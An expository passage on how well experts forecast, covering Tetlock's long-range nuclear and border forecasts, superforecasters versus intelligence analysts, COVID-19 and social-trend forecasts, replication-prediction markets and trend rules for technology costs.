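Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, thinks nobody should have expected more from the experts. He argues that expertise is knowing an unusual number of facts about a subject, and that training in a subject doesn't include a reliable method for turning those facts into predictions. His argument fits the book's comparison between fields, but it can't be true of every subject, because specialists did turn their knowledge into better forecasts in at least one of Tetlock's experiments.

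### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Kahneman and Klein took the experts' failure to mean that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock's book could not settle this because nearly all its forecasts covered five years or less. However, he had also asked a few participants to forecast 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecast periods ended in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues scored two sets of forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and have carried out at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, through secession or a dispute with a neighbour. The researchers chose these topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, because borders and nuclear status change slowly and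 the causes of change are partly known. Nobody can name the American president 25 years in advance, but an attentive person could see in 1988 that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a bomb.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers classified four participants in 1988 and eleven in 1997 as proliferation specialists, and nine in 1997 as specialists in border conflicts. They based this on what participants said about their own careers. In 1997, for example, participants could claim the highest levels of expertise only if they had written on the topic. The remaining participants were well-educated professionals with expertise in other fields. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

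| Question | Years ahead | Base-rate rule | Other participants | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule is hard to beat here because it gives every country the frequency of change that later occurred, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The proliferation specialists still clearly beat it over 10 and 25 years, and the other participants beat it more narrowly. On borders, both groups beat the rule, and neither group outperformed the other.

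The specialists' advantage on proliferation was mostly in discrimination. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that the specialists' AUC, a measure of discrimination, fell only from 0.98 for forecasts 5 years out to 0.97 for forecasts 25 years out, while the others' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

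The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries show where the difference arose:

| Country | Specialists | Other participants | Declared nuclear power by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

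These results rest on very few events. The 42 questions had only five positive outcomes, all from the three countries that became declared nuclear powers (India appeared only in the 1988 survey, and the other two in both). The significance test uses 126 data points, but these are the same 42 questions at three horizons, so the test overstates how certain the result is. The participants also worked fast, at about one country a minute, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero.

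Both groups probably also raised their estimates too little for longer time horizons. If the risk of an event stays constant, a probability $f$ over five years implies $1-(1-f)^5$ over 25 years, so a 20% chance becomes 67%. Most participants who put the five-year chance at 10% or more gave lower long-range estimates than this formula implies. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula, but the difference between specialists and others was not statistically significant.

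### Would the specialists have won in a different history?

Iran came close to building a bomb, and some of the failed secessions nearly succeeded. Tetlock and colleagues therefore rescored the forecasts as if such events had happened. This check is useful because a result that depends on one near miss is weak evidence of skill.

Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' lead, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had rated Iran as the bigger risk. Adding Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya reduced it to 0.36. In their reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues say that the lead would "vanish fast" if an Iranian bomb had set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond, but their own four-country test doesn't support this. The lead would vanish only if nuclear weapons had spread more widely, to countries such as Egypt or Japan that the specialists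 had nearly ruled out. On borders, independence for Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan would not have given either group a significant lead.

In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other participants gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened. Had one happened before 2007, their average Brier score on the nuclear war questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others (lower is better).

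Nobody knows which group was closer to the true risk. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, there would still have been a 28% chance ($0.95^{25}$) of no war in those 25 years, so the absence of war is weak evidence about who judged the risk correctly. The proliferation forecasts are better evidence because they cover many countries, some of which acquired nuclear weapons and most of which did not.

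### Why proliferation and not borders?

In their reply to three political scientists who commented on the study, Tetlock and colleagues describe Daniel Treisman's argument that expertise helps when causes are moderately regular. If causes are very regular, non-specialists get the answer right too, and if they are very irregular, nobody does. Building a bomb has well-defined requirements, whereas borders change for many reasons that differ from case to case. Treisman also pointed out that long-range forecasts are sometimes easier than short-range ones. For example, the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to see over decades.

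Etel Solingen suggested that the non-specialists had followed a popular theory of international relations. According to this theory, states can't rely on anyone else to protect them, so any threatened state that can build a bomb eventually will. In 1963, President Kennedy expected 25 or more nuclear powers on similar grounds, and there are nine today. The specialists also took account of domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military strikes. Tetlock calls people who combine several ideas like this "foxes", and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". The forecasts partly support Solingen. The non-specialists gave higher probabilities than the specialists did to Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Egypt, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, but not to Germany or Iran.

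The third commentary, Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that some topics are technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss essential facts. Someone who follows Iran's nuclear programme in the newspapers may not know how hard the remaining steps are, and will therefore think Iran could have a weapon sooner than it could. Forecasting border disputes takes less technical knowledge, so the outsider is at less of a disadvantage.

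Poast also objects to scoring yes-or-no forecasts, because good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major war. The forecast appears to have failed, but it assumed that NATO would dissolve, and NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. It is safer to say that events never tested it, since we don't know what would have happened without NATO. Conditional forecasts may be more useful to a government that can influence the condition, but researchers can score only those whose condition comes true.

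The simplest objection is that the specialists got lucky on one topic out of two. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they chose the questions to favour the forecasters, and they don't regard the study as decisive. But they argue that easy cases such as Sweden don't explain the specialists' lead, because it remained both when they counted only the three actual proliferators as hard cases and when they added Iran and other closely watched states. The study is good evidence that skilled 25-year forecasts are possible, but weak evidence about how often they are possible.

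### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

Much of generalist forecasters' reputation comes from a tournament that the U.S. intelligence community's research agency began in 2011. Tetlock co-led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and had them work together. In 2013, the columnist David Ignatius reported in the *Washington Post* that the project's best forecasters had beaten intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%.

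People who repeat the figure usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, but a review explains why the paper doesn't support the claim. Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so the price could serve as a probability. The project's best method scored 0.15 on a version of the Brier score, where lower is better, and the analysts' market scored 0.23, a gap of about a third. But the two sides combined their members' opinions in different ways.

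The project's best method was a weighted average, which gave more influence to people with a good record, relevant expertise and favourable test scores. It then "extremised" the result, meaning that it moved the average closer to 0 or 1. A standard way to do this is

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where $p$ is the average forecast and $a$ is a number greater than 1. With $a = 2$, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that if many people lean the same way for different reasons, the group has more evidence than any one member, and the plain average is too cautious. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to about 0.02. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.71, so the adjustment helps only when the group really does know more than its members.

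The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, but a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. This suggests that a good part of the 30% gap came from how the forecasts were combined, and that the analysts might have closed much of it if someone had pooled their opinions the same way. Nobody has tried this with the same data, so the size of the effect is unknown. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although they reported that several others were almost as accurate.

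The comparison didn't isolate superforecasters either. Tim Oliver, commenting on the review, pointed out that the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. The company that grew out of the project confirmed to the reviewers that the study had no superforecaster-only group. The reviewers then corrected their text and said they knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market.

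The analysts may not have been acting as domain experts. Another commenter, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in government, noted that analysts tend to specialise, while the tournament's questions covered the whole world. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble for fun. The analysts' access to secret information could also have hurt their forecasts, because people tend to trust such information too much.

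Analysts' ordinary written reports are even harder to score, because someone first has to turn their words into probabilities. In one case the review mentions, several readers did this for the same kind of reports, and the average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader. Readers who were good forecasters themselves produced better scores, so the results apparently reflected the readers' skill at least as much as the analysts'.

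The reviewers looked for fairer tests that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of specialists. They found only one, an unpublished extension of a study of disease forecasts, in which the forecasters were about 3% better. In the best published study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. It is impressive if generalist forecasters with no training in a subject can match specialists, but that is a much smaller claim than the one that became famous.

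### Social scientists and social trends

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments for teams of social scientists. Teams predicted monthly figures for up to 12 American trends, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received the same 39 months of past data and forecast the year from May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, used the latest data to forecast the remaining half-year. A sample of 802 members of the public received the same information as the teams in the first tournament.

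Because the trends use different scales, the researchers divided each average error by the typical month-to-month change in the past data. A score of 2 means the forecasts were off by an average of twice that change.

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the public. They were significantly better on four of the 12 trends (life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of gender bias), but a second statistical analysis found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction. They also did poorly against three simple rules based on the historical average, a random walk and a straight line. The teams beat all three rules on only one trend in the first tournament and five in the second. In the second tournament, a straight line predicted polarisation with about half their error.

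Some of the error was due to bad timing. The first forecasts began just as the pandemic was changing people's lives, and many teams, like the public, started from the last few data points. Their errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, when several trends moved back towards normal. An extra half-year of data improved the forecasts, whether teams were updating an old forecast or making their first. Social scientists might do better in calmer years, but linear extrapolation might too.

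In the first tournament, 42% of the teams' forecasts relied only on theory or intuition, and these were no better than the public's. Forecasts that used past data were significantly better, and simpler statistical models beat complex ones. Teams were more accurate if they had members from several disciplines, had entered forecasting tournaments before, or had published research on the topic, though publishing explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

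The Forecasting Collaborative suggests several reasons for the overall result. Social scientists mostly study individuals and small groups, and effects at that scale may not add up to trends in a whole society. For example, a psychologist may understand why people become prejudiced but be unable to predict whether the national average will rise in a given month. Laboratory effects are often small, and published studies tend to overstate them. Graduate training in these fields emphasises explaining past data and rarely covers prediction.

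### Experts and the public in the first weeks of COVID-19

Experts did better against the public on the pandemic itself. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey that asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public four questions about COVID-19 up to the end of the year. The experts, recruited through social media, were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. The table gives the median answers, with a separate column for the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

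| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts were closer on every question. Their lead was smallest on deaths, where everyone's answer was far too low, and much larger on infections and fatality rates, for which the outcomes are themselves estimates. An epidemiologist would have known in April 2020 that official counts missed most infections. Someone who relied on the confirmed cases in the news would have thought the disease rarer and deadlier than it was, and the public's answers fit this pattern. So much of the experts' advantage came from knowing more about the present. They knew less about how the government,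 the public and the virus would behave for the rest of the year, and this affected deaths the most.

The experts were also overconfident. Recchia and colleagues asked for a range with a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Depending on the question, 36% to 57% of the experts' ranges contained it, compared with 8% to 20% of the public's. A government that relied on the experts' ranges would have prepared for too small an epidemic, but it would still have been better off than one that relied on public opinion.

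Specialists can know more than the public and still forecast worse than a model. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three studies, one on influenza and two on COVID-19, that compared people's predictions with those of mathematical and statistical models. People tended to predict cases better than the models did. In both COVID-19 studies, they predicted deaths worse than a combination of models, and the pattern was the same among self-declared experts. A plausible reason is that most people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected, so a model can estimate deaths from recent cases. New cases depend on lockdowns, holidays and public mood, and people may notice changes in these before a model can account for them.

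### What gave some specialists an advantage

The proliferation and COVID-19 specialists knew facts that were directly relevant to their forecasts. A country's progress in making bomb material limits how soon it can test a weapon, and the share of infections that go uncounted affects any estimate of the fatality rate. The social scientists' theories were less directly relevant because they explained why a person might become more prejudiced or less happy, while the forecast was of a monthly average for a whole country.

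It also matters whether anyone can specialize in the whole set of questions. One community of experts monitors all twenty or so countries that might build a nuclear bomb. But Tetlock and colleagues ask how many people could claim expertise on secession in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Iraq, Canada and Spain, and also on the border between China and India. A border specialist in the 1997 survey may have been almost an outsider on most of the 40 questions. If so, the study shows that general expertise in border conflict helps little with forecasting, but it does not show how well an expert on Sudan would have forecast events there.

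Another difference is that the COVID-19 experts were compared with the public, while Tetlock's specialists were compared with people who had advanced training in related subjects. On all four questions, numerate members of the public came closer to the experts' answers than the public as a whole did, and economists or physicists would likely have come closer still. Specialists who outperform only the public may know only what an educated outsider could learn in a day or two.

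Kahneman and Klein's conditions for sound intuition don't explain the proliferation specialists' success very well. Few countries had ever built a bomb, so nobody in 1988 could have had much practice at forecasting it, and feedback on a 25-year forecast comes after 25 years. The specialists more likely worked from a few well-chosen facts. Tetlock and colleagues think that four questions might be enough to reproduce their forecasts:

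- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe that its survival is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties calm its fears?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop?

A country is at high risk if the answers are yes, yes, no and no. This rule resembles the formulas that predicted job performance better than psychologists did, in which people supplied the ratings and a fixed rule combined them. Tetlock and colleagues suggest giving non-specialists such a checklist in a new tournament, running from 2024 to 2049, to see whether they become "instant experts". If they do, the specialists' contribution was knowing which questions to ask. Someone would still have to answer those questions for each country, and judging whether a secret weapons programme is active may itself take a specialist.

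## Can scientists and engineers predict results in their own fields?

Scientists rarely record what they expect an experiment to find, though their fields might otherwise be good places to learn to forecast. They try to ask questions that have clear answers, and an experiment can give an answer in weeks, whereas a forecast about nuclear weapons can take 25 years to check. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran an experiment, kept most of the results hidden even from themselves, and asked 208 academic experts to predict them.

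### Predicting how hard people will work

The experiment measured effort at a dull task. Online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. DellaVigna and Pope randomly assigned 9,861 workers to 18 versions of the task, whose instructions differed in essentially one paragraph. Some versions paid a bonus for points. Others tried to motivate workers in ways that interest psychologists and behavioural economists, such as comparing them with other workers or donating to charity. The forecasters saw the average scores for three versions (no bonus, a 1-cent rate and a 10-cent rate) and predicted the averages for the other 15.

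The experts were economists and psychologists, most of whom had taken part in conferences on behavioural economics or decision-making. DellaVigna and Pope also surveyed 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers. They offered prizes that shrank with the square of the forecaster's errors, so forecasters had an incentive to give their honest best guess.

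On average, an individual expert's forecasts were off by 169 points, or about 8% of the typical score. The PhD students were at least as accurate. The undergraduates were somewhat less accurate, the MBA students significantly less, and the online workers much less.

The experts lost this advantage when DellaVigna and Pope measured only how well people ranked the 15 versions. In every group, the typical person's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group, the correlation was 0.95 for the online workers, 0.83 for the experts and 0.71 for the MBA students.

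The online workers had a good idea of which versions would motivate people more, but they underestimated the scores overall. A quarter of them underestimated the average across the 15 versions by at least 200 points, while almost none of the experts did.

An invented example with three versions shows why the two measures can disagree:

| Version | True score | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
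| Thank-you note | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| Small bonus | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Large bonus | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,850 |
| Average error | | 200 | 117 |

Forecaster B has much smaller errors but would recommend the wrong version. A company that wants to choose the best of several incentives should prefer A, while one that has to budget for the bonuses should prefer B. People often ask scientists which option is best, and the experts in this study were no better than undergraduates at judging that.

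Differences among the experts had little effect on their accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and highly cited researchers did worse than less cited ones, although the experts had expected the opposite. Experts who had published on the motive behind a particular version predicted its result no better than other experts, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about eight points, or 5% of the average error. Experience running studies with this pool of online workers didn't help either.

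One explanation is that the experts' knowledge was about a different question. A researcher who has studied charitable giving may know that donations motivate people without knowing how many extra key presses a donation will produce in ten minutes. Anyone who has done a boring job for money also has some relevant experience.

DellaVigna and Pope also used effort, confidence and accuracy on a trial question to pick promising forecasters. The fifth of undergraduates and PhD students who ranked highest on these measures beat the average expert by 15% on other questions, and online workers chosen the same way matched the experts.

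### Five opinions are much better than one

The average of all 208 expert forecasts was off by only 93 points and was more accurate overall than 96% of the individual experts. On a typical version of the task, 37% of the experts were closer to the truth than the average was, but they were usually different people from one version to the next.

As with the manager and the formula, averaging helps because the forecasters make partly different errors. Let $b$ be the typical error that all the experts share and $s$ the typical size of the individual part. The typical error of an average of $n$ experts is then

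$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

The experts' figures give a $b$ of about 93 and an $s$ of about 141, if we treat the average errors as typical ones. The formula predicts an error of 112 points for five experts and 98 for twenty. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts of randomly drawn groups of these sizes, the errors were 114 and 99. So most of the benefit comes from the first five opinions. More experts of the same kind can't remove the remaining 93 points, because the whole group shares that error.

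### Forecasts of 66 studies

Pressing keys for small payments is a narrow test. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses a much wider collection of forecasts from the Social Science Prediction Platform. Between 2020 and 2024, the platform received 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, and results are available for 66 of those projects.

The average forecast again predicted the actual effect quite well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, whereas in the key-pressing study confident students and online workers had been more accurate, so confidence does not seem to be a reliable sign of accuracy or inaccuracy.

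The forecasters also expected treatments to have larger effects than they had. A plausible cause is that journals prefer to publish studies that found an effect, so researchers seldom read about treatments that failed. Similarly, a manager sees how the firm's recruits perform but not how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### Will a finding replicate?

Researchers can also forecast whether a published finding will replicate, that is, whether a new study of the same question will get a similar result. Since about 2012, several large projects have repeated published experiments, usually with more participants. A replication usually counts as successful if it produces a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

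Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, combined four projects in which researchers, mostly academics, had forecast replication results. The researchers first gave probabilities in a survey, then traded in a prediction market, where prices serve as probabilities. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, report a similar exercise for papers released during the pandemic before peer review.

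In the table, a forecast counts as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. I calculated the last column, which gives the score of someone who knew the more common outcome and predicted it every time.

| Findings | Number | Replicated | Survey right | Market right | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 58% | 70% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
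| Psychology, repeated by many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 66% | 72% | 69% | 66% |

Across the four older projects, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%. The last column is a demanding comparison, because nobody knew in advance how many findings would replicate. But it matters for the economics and COVID-19 studies, where the market did little or no better than someone who predicted that every finding would replicate.

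The researchers were too optimistic. The average market price implied that 63% of the findings in the older projects would replicate, but only 49% did. Their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Only three of the 31 findings that market prices predicted would fail went on to replicate, whereas about a third of those predicted to replicate did not. Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to flaws in the replications. Gordon and colleagues point out that two of the projects had limited statistical power, so they could have missed real effects that were smaller than first reported.

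The largest forecasting exercise so far was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared two ways of forecasting replicability for 3,000 papers. One used surveys and prediction markets, and the other had groups discuss each paper before giving estimates. Both had a median AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. The markets classified 73% of the findings correctly and the discussion groups 68%. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports higher figures of 76% and 78%, but these come from the best-performing measure for each method.

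Only 37 replications were available to check these forecasts. If about half succeeded, the AUC's margin of error is roughly ±0.16, so the true value could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

Three teams in the same programme built automated systems to make these predictions, and none was consistently effective. The programme began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about what current AI models could do.

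### How much do the forecasters add to the p-value?

A formula that uses only a study's p-value can do well at predicting which findings will replicate. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, so a smaller p-value is usually stronger evidence. In the four projects that Gordon and colleagues combined, about 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. These rates imply that about 45% of the findings had p-values of 0.005 or less. Predicting that only those findings would replicate would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets.

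In the COVID-19 study, the market's organisers set each claim's starting price from its original p-value. The starting prices were right for about 22 of the 29 claims (76%), and the final prices for about 20 (69%). This gap is too small to show that trading made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

Marcoci and colleagues also compared 98 experienced participants, most of them graduate students or working researchers, with 88 undergraduates and other beginners. The experienced group had published far more and scored much higher on a test of statistics and research methods. After discussion, the beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced group 61%, although a second measure of accuracy showed no difference. Neither test scores nor experience of research on research reliably predicted accuracy. The experienced participants were experts in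 judging social science, but few had specialised in the papers' specific subjects.

An earlier experiment that Marcoci and colleagues describe suggests that predicting whether findings will replicate requires little training. In it, 233 members of the public and first-year psychology students judged 27 social science findings. Those who read only a short description of each finding were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told how strong the statistical evidence was, with an explanation of the figure, were right 67% of the time.

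Researchers did much worse when there was no original study to examine. In another DARPA-funded project, 39 participants forecast 22 tests of whether established theories would hold in new settings. According to Marcoci and colleagues, the survey and the market were each right half the time. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, the report on that project, notes that an original p-value "is by definition not available" for such tests. It also lists other possible reasons for the poor results, including the small number of tests and the unusual statistical method. Still, the results are what we would expect if much of the skill in forecasting replications comes from judging the strength of the original evidence.

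### When cancer researchers judged their own field

Cancer researchers with strong credentials were still too optimistic when they forecast the results of replications of five mouse experiments. The study, by Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), is summarised by Marcoci and colleagues. The researchers had all written papers similar to the ones they were judging, and they averaged about 90 publications and 4,500 citations each.

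None of the five experiments replicated. The researchers were right only 30% of the time about whether a replication would find a statistically significant effect. They were right 59% of the time about whether it would find an effect at least about as large as the original, because more of them doubted that it would meet this stricter condition.

The answer was "no" for all five studies, so the forecasts show that these researchers expected too many successes, but not whether they can tell good findings from bad ones. If researchers mostly read published successes and nobody repeats the experiments, it's hard to see how they would learn to expect failure.

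### Why replication may be easier to judge than effect size

Forecasting whether a study will replicate only requires deciding whether its effect is real enough to appear again. The forecaster already has the hypothesis, the direction of the effect, and a published measure of the evidence. Forecasting the size of the effect requires estimating a number, and the obvious starting point, the published effect, is usually too large.

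The average effect in SCORE's replications was a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attribute some of this decline to their decision to replicate only positive results. Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.10, and many teams each study 150 people. Chance moves each team's estimate up or down by about 0.08, and an estimate has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant results, every published estimate will be at least 60% too high, even though no team has done anything wrong. A forecaster who relies on the published figure will correctly predict a positive effect but greatly overestimate its size.

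Whether a finding counts as replicated can depend on the method used to judge it. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers and judged success by 13 methods, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A forecast that half the findings will replicate is therefore too high by one method and too low by another, so anyone who collects such forecasts has to specify the method first.

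Effect sizes are also easier to forecast with a suitable reference point. The experts in the key-pressing study knew the results of three versions in advance, so they had a rough idea of how many points participants score and how strongly participants respond to money. A scientist who asks colleagues to forecast the size of a new effect could give them the results of a few similar treatments, preferably from replications.

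### Two rules for the cost of a technology

Engineers often have better reference points than this, because they may have decades of price records. Two simple rules use these records to forecast a technology's cost.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Forecasters have extended this observation, known as Moore's law, to costs, which they assume fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law goes back to 1936, when the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how aeroplanes cost less as manufacturers build more of them. Under this law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

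$$\text{Moore: } c_t = c_0(1-m)^t \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c_t = c_0\left(\frac{Q_t}{Q_0}\right)^{-w}$$

Here $c_0$ is the cost today, $c_t$ the cost after $t$ years, and $m$ the yearly fall in cost. $Q_0$ and $Q_t$ are cumulative production today and after $t$ years, and $w$ measures how quickly cost falls as production grows. Each doubling of production multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$.

Suppose a battery costs $100 today. Its cost has fallen by 10% a year, while cumulative production has doubled every two years. Under Moore's law, the cost in ten years will be $100 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about $35. Under Wright's law, each doubling has cut the cost by 19%, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The forecast then depends on how many batteries people make:

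| Cumulative production over the next ten years | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles five times, as before | $35 | $35 |
| Doubles only twice | $35 | $66 |
| Doubles ten times | $35 | $12 |

When production grows at a steady rate, the two rules give the same forecast, so data from such a period can't show which is correct. The difference matters to a government considering subsidies. If Wright's law describes a cause, paying manufacturers to make more batteries will make batteries cheaper. But falling prices may also cause production to grow, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

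Wright's law can account for a boom or a slump, but unlike Moore's law, which predicts cost from the date alone, it requires a forecast of production, which may be as hard to make as a forecast of cost.

Either rule should come with a range. Suppose we have 25 years of battery costs, and the yearly changes have typically varied by about ten percentage points around the average fall of 10%. If each year's variation is independent of the last, the typical error of a Moore's law forecast $t$ years ahead, on a logarithmic scale, is about

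$$0.10\sqrt{t + \frac{t^2}{25}}$$

The first term comes from the unpredictable changes in each future year. The second comes from error in estimating the trend from 25 years of noisy data, which builds up over time. The formula gives about 0.10 for one year ahead and 0.37 for ten years ahead, so a typical ten-year forecast misses by a factor of about 1.45. The forecast of $35 then becomes a range from $24 to $51, with roughly a one-in-three chance that the true cost will fall outside it. An engineer who gives a range of $30 to $40 is claiming to know a lot that is not in the price history.

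Sometimes an engineer has a broken-leg cue, which is information that the trend line leaves out. Suppose that $30 of the battery's $100 cost is for a metal that won't get any cheaper. The other $70 must then account for all of the recent fall of $10 a year, so it's falling by about 14% a year. After ten years at that rate, it will have dropped to about $15, and the battery will cost $45 instead of the $35 projected by the trend line.

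But the engineer assumes that manufacturers will keep using the same amount of the metal. If they find a way to use half as much, the cost will be close to $30, and the trend line will have been more accurate. Detailed knowledge can make a forecast too pessimistic because an engineer may know what keeps costs from falling today without knowing what invention will remove that obstacle.

### What old technology forecasts can tell us

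Testing whether engineers' judgment usually beats a trend line requires many old forecasts with known results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that relies on long-range forecasts in its decisions, looked for such a record. Its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concludes that it is difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 "to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might or might not include a chess computer. Another was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of reliable. Others were precise, such as one from 1977 that the average American car would travel 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

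Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year and left some doubt about what counts as a city.

Even a clear list of hits and misses would not have been enough to judge the forecasts. Few forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can assess their calibration. Hardly any of the exercises compared the forecasts with a poll of educated people or an extrapolated trend, which would have shown how easy the questions were.

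Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study to do better, with a target of at least 400 forecasts that researchers could check. The 2018 study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and this produced some strange results:

- A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985.
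- A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that would be in use for deep-space communication in 1985. The study recorded an error of 13 years because the same antennas had been in place since 1972.
- One forecast said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. It isn't a forecast of when anything would happen, so the study's method of comparison with random guesses did not apply to it.

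Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. It does suggest that other researchers could score the same collection by better methods.

The forecasts that people remember are even less useful as evidence. Open Philanthropy notes that people tend to argue for or against long-range forecasting by listing a few predictions that look prescient or a few that failed badly. If 1,000 engineers each made a prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about 50 would be right by luck. A book about the ten most far-sighted or the ten most foolish would therefore not be evidence for or against forecasting skill.

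So these older exercises can't settle whether experts forecast technology better or worse than a simple rule. They also aren't good evidence that experts have no skill, since most of the exercises could not have detected skill if it existed.

### Where scientists and engineers get scored feedback

Scientists and engineers get very different feedback on the various forecasts that their work involves.

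| Forecast | When the answer arrives | What the forecaster can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Result of one's own next experiment | Weeks or months | A lot, if there is a written forecast to compare |
| Whether another team's finding will replicate | Often never | Nothing, unless someone repeats the study |
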